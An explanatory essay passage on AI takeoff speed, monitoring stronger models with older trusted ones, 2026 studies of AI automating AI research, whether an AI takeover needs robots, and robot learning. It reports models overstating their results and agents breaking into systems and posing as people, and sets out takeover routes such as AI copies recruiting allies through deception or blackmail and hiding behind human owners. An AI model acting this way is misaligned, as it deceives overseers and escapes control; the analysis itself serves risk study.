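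The same calculation applies to institutions. If they need 12 months to respond to a new ability and AI capability doubles every d months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) before they respond.

| Doubling time (d) | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 64 times |

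One convenient measure of capability is the length of job that an AI can finish. Suppose a government starts writing rules for systems that can do one-hour jobs, and the rules take effect a year later. If capability doubles every 24 months, the systems can by then do jobs of about an hour and 25 minutes. If it doubles every four months, they can do a full day's work, and if it doubles every month, about two years' work. Halving the response time helps most when the rise is fastest. With monthly doubling, it reduces the growth in capability before the rules take effect from 4,096-fold to 64-fold, but with doubling every 24 months, only from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold.

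The formula does not include the arrival date. If ability doubled every month, a response that took 12 months would come too late in 2080 just as it would in 2028, unless people had used the extra decades to prepare responses in advance.

Delays of this kind already occur. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the AI company Anthropic's account of the risks of automating research with the models it had on 15 July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July. The delay harmed nobody, but the reviewers had unusually good access, and a legislature would probably take longer.

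AI Impacts lists several objections. AI may not accelerate events much more than earlier technologies did, and the argument would seem to justify alarm about many technologies that turned out to be manageable. Deliberate steering may also matter less to a civilisation's survival than people suppose. These objections are reasons to doubt that speed alone leads to extinction, which is very rare, but they do not show that a fast rise is as safe as a slow one.

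A more practical objection is that AI can also speed up the response. If AI systems can find a fault, test a repair and brief a minister in a week, 12 months is too high a figure for the formula. But people would then have to trust these systems at a time when new ones arrive too quickly to examine.

A gradual rise can also be dangerous. It gives people more opportunities to stop, but they may use none of them if no single year brings a shock. They may instead keep handing small decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back, which is roughly what Butler expected.

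### Older models as guards

Forethought hopes that weaker, trusted AI systems can guard stronger ones, but this depends on how far apart they are in ability. In one experiment in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), an AI agent worked on an assigned task and sometimes also pursued a different one, while another model reviewed its actions for signs of the second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models.

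A fast takeoff widens that difference. If developers need six months to decide that a model is trustworthy, their guard is always at least six months old. The last column of the table shows the resulting gap in capability. The newest model is 1.2 times as capable as its guard if capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A guard can sometimes be effective despite being less capable than the system it watches, because recognising a break-in is easier than carrying one out, and developers can run many guards at once. Nobody knows how large a gap these advantages can make up for, but they are unlikely to make up for a 64-fold gap if that number reflects a real difference in what the systems can plan and conceal.

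Developers might also use the new models to speed up safety research, so that safeguards improve as quickly as the models' abilities. This depends on whether the models can tell good safety research from bad, which is hard to test because experienced researchers do not always agree. Anthropic looked for cases where people agree when it built a benchmark from 92 pairs of research proposals, but still estimated that a human safety researcher would share the benchmark's preference only 77% of the time.

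### How the date affects the speed

Forethought expects AI's abilities to rise more slowly if advanced AI arrives late. One reason may be that some of the ways AI can contribute to its own progress are much faster than others. A software improvement can take effect within days, but a new chip takes a year or more to design and manufacture, and a new chip factory takes several years to build. If software improvements alone were enough for an explosion in ability, researchers would probably set one off fairly early, because they look for such improvements all the time. If none has happened by 2045, software gains are probably hard to find, and further progress will have to wait for better or more chips.

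The inference is weaker than it looks. AI might instead be late because researchers lack a single idea. If they stumbled on it in 2045, when the world has far more computing power than it has now, AI's abilities would rise faster than if they had found it earlier.

A deliberate pause could have the same effect. *Hardware overhang* is existing computing power that developers have not yet been able to use for more capable AI. A new idea or a change in the law can let them use it all at once. Suppose a government bans larger training runs for eight years but does not restrict the chip industry, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. When the ban ends, a developer can buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money and go through four doublings in one training run. Without the ban, those doublings would have taken eight years, and people would have seen the systems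 in between.

Several things could make the overhang smaller. Chip companies invest heavily because AI developers buy their chips, and a ban would reduce those orders. If the doubling time rose to four years as a result, the factor after eight years would be 4 instead of 16. The government could also lift the limit in steps, allowing one doubling every six months, which would spread four doublings over two years. Developers who skip several model sizes also miss what they would have learned from building them, so their first attempt at the largest size might well fail.

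The length of the pause matters most. With chips improving at the original rate, a six-month pause leaves an overhang of only 1.2 times. The objection is therefore weak against the short pause Bostrom favours, once a capable system exists for researchers to study, but much stronger against a long ban on training that lets chips pile up.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

How fast the rise will be depends largely on the loop that Good described, and researchers can now measure parts of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an investigation for which a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively put about 80% of the acceleration down to help from AI. The estimate ranges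 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much clearer once the data include models the company has not released. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for Good's loop.)

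A doubled pace could mean that AI is doing research on its own or only helping people do theirs. Three studies from 2026 tested which parts of research AI can do by itself.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. On each of eight research tasks, a model designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments every time, on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, needed less than half as much computing as the experts to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 a run on average, against $9,123 for an expert. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025,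 and every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn had 540 of the models' solutions classified by novelty, none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human solutions did either, so the tasks may not have required invention. The tasks were also unusually tidy, with a scoring rule that real research seldom has. In a trial on four tasks, hiding that rule roughly halved an earlier model's efficiency, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

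*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI models can invent. The group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a new way of training a model after its initial training. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their reports. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better, but still did not match it.

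*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question on this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents responded to criticism from AI reviewers by adding caveats instead of changing direction, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second system, built on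 GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

Together, the studies show that AI has partly closed the loop. It can do the engineering and improve results on a known measure at least as efficiently as experts, but people still supply most of the new ideas and have to judge whether a result is real and when to abandon an approach. How much this human contribution matters is less clear, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving results on well-defined measures. If most of it comes from steady improvement, the loop may be closer to complete than two rejected papers suggest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic already says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

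The share of research that people still do also affects how suddenly the pace could change. Suppose that AI does half of the work 100 times faster than people, who do the other half at their usual speed. Research then goes only about twice as fast overall, because the human half takes as long as before. If AI takes over 80% of the work, research goes about five times as fast. If it takes over the last 20% as well, research goes 100 times as fast, or as fast as chips and experiments allow. A doubled pace in 2026 is therefore compatible with Christiano's gradual rise, but one would also expect to see it shortly before a sudden rise.

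## Whether a takeover would need robots

AI needs people for more than research. People also mine the quartz for chips, run the chip factories and keep the power stations going, and software cannot do this work without machines to carry out its instructions. Some sceptics conclude that a takeover would have to wait for capable robots. That is a good argument against a takeover in which the AI deliberately kills everyone, but a much weaker one against a takeover that leaves people alive.

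### An AI that kills the people it needs

Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead at once. In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI), AI Impacts replied that if everyone did drop dead at once, the AI would probably lose too. In Čapek's play, the robots make this mistake by winning their war before they know how to make more robots.

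Data centres draw power from a grid, and the grid depends on power stations whose parts break. People make and install the replacements. The chips last only about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Only a few companies, in different countries, can carry out each step. Much of what their engineers know has never been written down, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

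A superintelligence might work all this out for itself, but AI Impacts points out that its future would then depend on skills it had never tried. Robots with perfect hands would not remove that risk, since most people have good hands and still need years to learn a trade. The AI could practise first, but people would notice it running a chip factory more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals.

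However, people might notice the preparations and not mind. Chip companies, for example, would like to buy an AI that can run a chip factory. A reader of the AI Impacts article suggested imagining an AI with as much influence as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company. Someone in that job could help AI keep running without people by paying for spare parts, backup power and a robotics project, none of which would look like preparation for killing anyone.

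The argument also concerns what an AI would want to do rather than what it could do. It assumes that the AI has long-term goals and must survive to pursue them. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might not care about dooming itself, though such an AI would also have less reason to seek power. An AI that overestimated its own skills might also kill everyone and then fail.

### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

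Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in January 2026, when people were arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" already existed. Cotra wanted a test whose meaning was harder to weaken. AI systems would pass if, after every human suddenly died, they could keep copying themselves indefinitely with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they operated.

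To avoid shutting down, the AIs would first need robots to maintain, and eventually replace, the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. Making more copies of themselves would be fairly easy at first, because they could fit more on the same chips by writing more efficient code or training smaller models to imitate the larger ones. Once those savings ran out, they would need more hardware. They would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and build more data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms.

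An AI's ability to do physical work would not be enough on its own. If people still did all of that work at power plants, the AI might not be able to build and deploy robots in time. Cotra does not expect this gap between what AI can do and what it is used for to last, because AI companies and chipmakers will want to automate their own work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether those jobs are essential.

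### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a single, distant threshold. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) divides the path to it into steps. She asks how much an industry's output would fall if all its human workers stopped working, and how much it would fall if all its AI systems stopped.

*Adequacy* is the first point at which the machines could produce something without people, however little. *Parity* is the first point at which losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would. *Supremacy* is the first point at which output would rise if the people left.

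Farming has not even reached adequacy. Without machinery, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without farmers they would fall by 100%, because the tractors would stand still. The two losses add up to more than 100% because farming depends on people and machines working together. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner adds expense to a chess program without improving its play. An industry at parity might lose 60% of its output without people and 80% without AI, so people would still be well worth having.

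Cotra applies the three steps to both AI research and AI production, which makes six milestones. AI production covers chips, chip factories and their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) gives Cotra's median dates for the two parity milestones. Cotra described the spacing of the other four in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in April 2026.

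| Milestone | What would happen if people stopped work | When Cotra expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Research adequacy | AI research would continue, perhaps very slowly | By about 2028 |
| Research parity | Research would slow down less than if the AIs stopped | Early 2030 |
| Research supremacy | Research would speed up | Within a year of research parity |
| Production adequacy | Machines would still produce some chips and power | After research supremacy |
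| Production parity | Production would fall less than if the AIs stopped | Mid-2032 |
| Production supremacy | Production would rise | After production parity |

In April, Cotra thought that AI agents left to do research alone would get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been shocked to learn that they could already just manage it. That would be hard to find out, because no company would hand its research to AIs that were only barely good enough.

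The production dates depend on the research dates. Cotra reasons that at research parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and the AIs they went on to build could learn mining, chipmaking and robot operation from far less data than today's systems need. After that, production would mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. If the intelligence explosion is slower than this, for any of the reasons Thorstad and Trammell give, the production dates would be later too.

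Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives median dates of early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for production parity, though his definition of production parity also requires AI to match people at everything needed to win a war. He warns that the gap between two medians can overstate the typical wait, because every step has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up and push the later median further out. For example, his medians for research parity and for AI that beats the top experts at all remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a typical wait of only about 1.75 years if research parity comes before 2035.

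An AI population could survive if machines alone could make a small fraction of the chips previously made with people's help, but it would shrink. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 12 million chips, that each lasts six years, and that factories make 6 million a year with people's help. If the machines alone could make only 3% as many, or 180,000 a year, the stock would shrink until it levelled off at 180,000 × 6, or about 1.1 million chips, less than a tenth of the original number. The machines would have to sustain that 3% rate at every essential step, including repairing the factories. If they could not do one of those steps at all, the stock would eventually fall to zero.

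Cotra thinks that by the time of production supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to. They might be able to take over much earlier.

### Keeping people at work

An AI could get round the supply-chain problem by leaving people alive to do the work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued on his blog Cold Takes that AI could defeat all of humanity combined. His definition of defeat includes killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and enslaved people could still do work such as repairing power stations.

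Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could recruit human allies with money they earned, or through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies could rent servers and buy land, so the AIs' headquarters would legally belong to a person and be hard for the authorities to recognise. Karnofsky simply assumes that the AIs want to do this and work together, and he admits that the threat of shutdown would make it harder for them.

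AI Impacts considered this reply and thought that persuading or enslaving everyone in the supply chain would be much harder than winning over a chosen few, because the workers are spread across the world. But most of them would not need persuading. A turbine engineer, for example, will probably keep repairing turbines as long as the power company pays, whoever controls it. If people later realised who was in charge, they might strike or sabotage the equipment, and an AI that needed them would have to bargain with them or threaten them. Dependence on people would therefore limit how an AI could treat them, as it did for Butler's machines, but it would not prevent the AI from taking control.

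The limit is weaker if the AI needs fewer people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. An AI would need something like a government to coerce that many. If it needed only a few thousand or a few hundred, a small group of frightened people or willing defectors might be enough.

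Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what it tells them, though he hopes they would not put up with it. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost. But he expects the AI to need far more than a few thousand workers, because the jobs are scattered. If it needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and others have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables.

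*Agent Risks and Oversight* (MINT Research, 2026) and *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describe unsanctioned actions that AI agents without bodies took in 2026, including breaking into other organisations' systems and posing as people online. These actions fall far short of commanding an army. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AI will ever overthrow governments by force and thinks that poorly controlled AI in military use is a more pressing danger. He quotes Cotra's description of a route to takeover in which agents gain control of an AI company and the systems it develops, and governments and armies later come to depend on those systems. The agents would need no robots of their own, but people would first have to hand over a great deal of control, which they could still refuse to do.

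### Salvaged chips and living machines

An AI that killed everyone might get by for a while on what people had left behind. The lifetime of five to seven years applies to chips in use, and a chip on a shelf ages much more slowly. An AI that collected 10 million chips, ran 100,000 at a time and replaced each after six years would use about 17,000 a year. The stock would last 600 years if the spares did not decay. The grid would probably fail within days, but solar panels and batteries can run a small data centre without it. The AI could also spend those centuries learning to make simpler chips with simpler machines, since its chips would not have to compete on price.

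The robots are a bigger problem than the chips. If a robot works for 100 hours before it breaks down, and other robots need 20 hours to repair it, repairs take up a fifth of the robots' working time. If a repair takes 100 hours, the robots have no time for anything else, and if it takes longer, the AI runs out of working robots. Starting small reduces the number of robots the AI needs but not how good they have to be. It also leaves the AI exposed to a single fire or flood. An AI with a few excellent robots might survive this way, but it would take a large risk for little benefit if people were still willing to do the work.

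Robots might also be unnecessary. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines might one day work like bacteria, which multiply within hours and need only common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so the supply-chain objection would hardly apply to them. Inventing the first one is the hard part. If it had the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, and enough raw material, its descendants would weigh a tonne after 60 doublings, or two months at one doubling a day.

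Lee does not rule this out, but thinks it might take decades. Aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, he says, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, frames the disagreement as one about how many years of progress at the old pace fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work in 2028. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a technology that was 50 years away would arrive in five, while at two it would take 25.

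Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, expects physical constraints to slow an AI takeover a great deal. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks that people who predict extinction treat the world like a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always wins. He argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, as would preparing a worldwide attack, and that people would probably notice the preparations. He mainly criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI kills everyone in 2030, once people have become an obstacle to its construction programme. That AI builds its factories first, which avoids the mistake of Čapek's robots, but Kaveh objects that it builds them far too fast.

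*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a similar order of events that doesn't depend on any new kind of machine. An AI first takes over one country without robots. It then builds up its robots, which are essential to the last step, releasing biological weapons.

### What divides Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it a less than 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening. His doubts are not mainly about intelligence, since he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Two forecasts from November 2026 about AI in general were much closer together than Cotra's and Lee's. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expected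 superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about why humanoid robots are not yet useful. Cotra suspects the problem is their AI, as with self-driving cars, in which case better AI could make use of bodies that factories already produce by the thousand. Lee suspects the problem is their bodies, especially their hands, which lack the touch and fine control of human hands. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because bad AI or bad hands would make a robot about equally useless in a factory.

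A dexterous robot would still fall short of Lee's standard if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. A human body can work for decades and heals from small cuts. Cotra asks whether one could extend the trend if robots had good enough bodies and production doubled every year. Lee accepts this for manufacturing costs, which tend to fall predictably as output grows, but not for repairs. His argument is stronger here, because the number of robots sold is weak evidence of how many still work a year later.

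The third disagreement is about know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra's first answer is that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, because demand for AI chips makes it profitable. Her second is that a more intelligent AI could start with the textbooks, do the job badly and improve by trial and error. Lee replies that factories have probably automated most of the routine work already, and that the rest may be hard to automate for the same reason that it is hard to teach in America. Cotra's first answer is reasonable for chip factories but less convincing for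 an obscure supplier of valves, whose work nobody has much reason to record.

The last few jobs matter because self-sufficiency needs all of them. Suppose an AI civilisation depends on 1,000 jobs, and machines have a 99% chance of being able to do each one without help. If the chances are independent, the probability that they can do all 1,000 is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. At 99.99% for each job, it is 90%. Lee expects companies to stop well short of full automation, buying specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job and hiring a person to carry the parts over or mend the machine. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the leftover jobs, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. If she is right, the chances are not independent, because a robot that can improvise one odd job can probably improvise most of them.

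Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch. Cotra would like to see graphs of how fast robotic hands are improving and how many humanoids factories make, and a detailed map of which jobs in AI production still need people. Lee would watch how much the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. He would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even with poor hands, since people could put bigger knobs on the machines the robots would operate.

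### What waits for robots and what does not

An AI that wants to survive has to wait until robots, or some biological substitute, can do the physical work it depends on before it kills everyone. It could take control sooner, because people could go on doing that work. People could also lose influence slowly without robots, which CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* calls "gradual disempowerment" and which need not involve killing anyone. An AI that does not care about its own survival, or misjudges its chances, could also cause a catastrophe without robots.

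If Lee is right about robots but very capable software arrives soon, AI systems could spend decades controlling people they still need. People would have some leverage during that time, since they could refuse to repair the power grid, and might use this to take back control. But the AI systems would have a strong reason to make people build their own robot replacements, and could put most of the world's engineers to work on the problem. Robots might then arrive in less than Lee's 50 years.

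## How robots go from one task to many

Cotra and Lee differ over how soon robots could take on the odd jobs that still need a person. A welding arm that has joined car doors for years may still be unable to pick up a dropped glove. The person who used to do the welding could also sweep the floor, look for a missing box and hold a door open. To replace that person, a robot needs many skills, including the ability to attempt jobs nobody has prepared it for.

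### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily get computers to match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but could hardly give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI for robots, has updated the examples, describing winning at chess and discovering a new drug as easy problems, and folding a shirt or clearing a table as among the hardest in engineering.

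Moravec's own explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built these skills into large parts of the brain. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and people find it hard because they have had little time to evolve the ability. It may not be very difficult in itself.

People also cannot describe their physical skills. A chess player can explain a move, and a programmer can turn the explanation into code, but nobody can say exactly how hard to squeeze a wet glass. A more recent explanation is that the internet holds trillions of words for a language model to learn from, but no comparable record of what people's muscles were doing.

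Some of these explanations are more convincing today than others. A neural network can now learn a grip from examples without anyone having to explain it, so the lack of a description matters less than it did. The time evolution took to produce a skill is weak evidence of how long engineers will need. The shortage of examples is still a problem, and much of today's robotics research is aimed at getting round it.

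### From a camera image to a motor command

Developers can get around the shortage by starting with a network that has already learned about the world from other sources. A *robot foundation model* is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to control robots in many tasks. The most common kind is a vision-language-action model, which Anthropic defines as a pretrained policy (the program that chooses a robot's actions) that turns camera images and an instruction directly into the motions of a robot arm.

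*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes in detail the model that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. For example, a robot with two arms might receive the instruction "fold the shirt". Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply images of the present moment and the last few seconds, and the robot's joints supply their current angles. An encoder converts all this into lists of numbers that the main network can process alongside the words of the instruction.

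The main network has 4 billion parameters, which are numbers that are adjusted during training. Physical Intelligence trained it starting from Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from text and pictures what shirts, sleeves and tables look like.

A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", then produces the movement. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a plausible motion, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Starting from noise lets it produce any one of several good movements. For example, a robot could pick up a shirt by either shoulder, but a network that averaged those two movements would grab the collar.

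The result is a list of 50 positions for the arms. Most of the company's robots use 50 positions a second, so the list covers one second of motion. The robot follows only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new list that uses newer pictures, so it revises its plan two or three times a second. A simple controller compares each position with where the arm actually is and drives the motors to close the gap.

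For longer jobs, a second network breaks an order such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can then draw what the robot's cameras should see when each step is finished. The image shows details that the words leave out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle.

Other companies start from models that generate video, or from huge amounts of simulated experience. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) note that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now uses some form of broad pretraining. The best evidence that pretraining helps comes from the Toyota Research Institute, which compared a pretrained model with models each trained on a single task. Across 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly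 every task.

### Demonstrations, simulation and the robot's own attempts

Robots mostly learn to handle objects from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes the usual procedure. An operator performs the task hundreds of times, and developers use the recordings to train a model to predict the operator's next action from the camera images.

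Collecting demonstrations is slow, because an hour of them takes at least an hour of somebody's time. The recordings also rarely show how to recover from a mistake, such as dropping a shirt, because skilled operators seldom make one. Small errors can build up over a long task until the robot faces a situation it has never encountered.

Physical Intelligence therefore also trains π0.7 on clumsy demonstrations, failures and attempts by its earlier models. Copying all of these equally would teach the robot to fail, so the company labels each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and includes the labels in the model's instructions during training. When the robot is put to work, its instructions specify quality 5 and no mistakes. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company considers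 this training recipe decisive, rather than the design of the network.

Some of those earlier attempts came from reinforcement learning, in which a robot practises a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. Physical Intelligence had used it to train separate specialist models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. π0.7, a single model, learned from recordings of the specialists' practice. It roughly matched all of them, and it folded varied laundry and built boxes faster than they did.

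Simulation has worked best for walking. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without breaking anything, and developers can vary the floor, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors until it copes with most combinations. In a conversation published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin says that most modern humanoids walk with controllers that learned in this way, and that robots at the RoboCup football tournament now fall down much less. Cloth, liquids and fingertips are harder to simulate accurately than a foot on a floor, so the method has helped less with *manipulation*, the handling of objects. (Biswas, incidentally, thinks that a humanoid is rarely the best robot for a job today, since a wheeled base is more stable and easier to control.)

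Better walking also explains some of the most popular robot videos. Dozens of Unitree G1 humanoids performed synchronised kung fu on Chinese national television in early 2026. *Inside the Robot Mind* explains that the moves began as motion-capture recordings of human experts, and that the display mainly demonstrated the part of the software that controls the body. A roundhouse kick takes excellent balance, but the robot doesn't have to find an object, pick it up or decide what to do with it.

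### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain tried to look beyond such videos by assessing how well the best robot of any shape could do each of 14 concrete tasks. They counted only robots that work without human control, which excludes most industrial robots. They placed each task on a five-level scale.

| Level | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
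| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | The real job, in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
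| Production deployment | The real job, commercially and at a profit | Picking warehouse items, working underwater |

Both of the tasks in production are easier than they may sound. An underwater robot inspects cables and pipes without touching them, and small errors in navigation matter little. A robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, but it would miss a glass it was reaching for. Warehouse picking does require handling objects, and Amazon's Vulcan arm can pick up both a book and a bag of sweets. But Amazon makes the task easier by designing the workplace around the arm, keeping people out of its zone and sending a person when it gets stuck.

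The closest any robot came to assembling furniture was at Berkeley, where one held planks in place while a human drove all the screws. The planks were all the same type, and the last one had special handles. The cooking robots could grill meat that someone else had cut up, but none had made pasta.

Laundry was in between. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Another company, DYNA Robotics, worked with simpler items, napkins and towels, which are flat rectangles of much the same size. One of its robots folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, and its robots folded over 200,000 towels for paying customers in three months.

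Robots succeed less often at harder skills. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of "Olympic" events for household robots, including opening a door with a key and spreading peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots attempted the events within months, with an average success rate of about 52%.

Robots typically took three to ten times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and people at home may not care how long the laundry takes. This argument is more convincing for homes than for factories. In 20 hours, a robot that takes four times as long as a person does five hours of human work, and one that takes ten times as long does two. To match a person's eight-hour shift, a robot could take at most two and a half times as long.

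### Why transfer was the bottleneck

The main obstacle Rivière and Denain identified was *transfer*, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training. One of Physical Intelligence's robots could unlock a door, but it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. The company had collected less than nine hours of data for most of the Olympic tasks. If each lock needed that much data, a building with 200 different locks would require up to 1,800 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

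A factory that makes the same thing every day doesn't need a robot that can transfer its skills to new situations, though an ordinary machine built for that one job will often be cheaper and faster than a robot that had to learn it. Homes and building sites change constantly, so robots there do need transfer. People buy new pans, leave the dishwasher half full and let food dry on the plates, and they won't want to retrain a robot each time.

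A video of a robot at work usually doesn't show how much of the scene the robot has seen before. Physical Intelligence has acknowledged that even impressive demonstrations are typically set where developers collected the training data, or somewhere very similar. The company tested its π0.5 model in homes that were new to it. After training in about 104 other homes, the model did nearly as well as a version that had trained in the test homes. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to tidy unfamiliar bedrooms, though it often needed several tries. In a new home, a later version folded 50 items it had never seen before.

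For the other household tasks, Rivière and Denain found almost no tests of transfer. Two months later, Stanford University's AI Index gave a similar picture, finding that robots failed at roughly 88% of household tasks (reported in Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*).

### Testing π0.7 on things it had not learned

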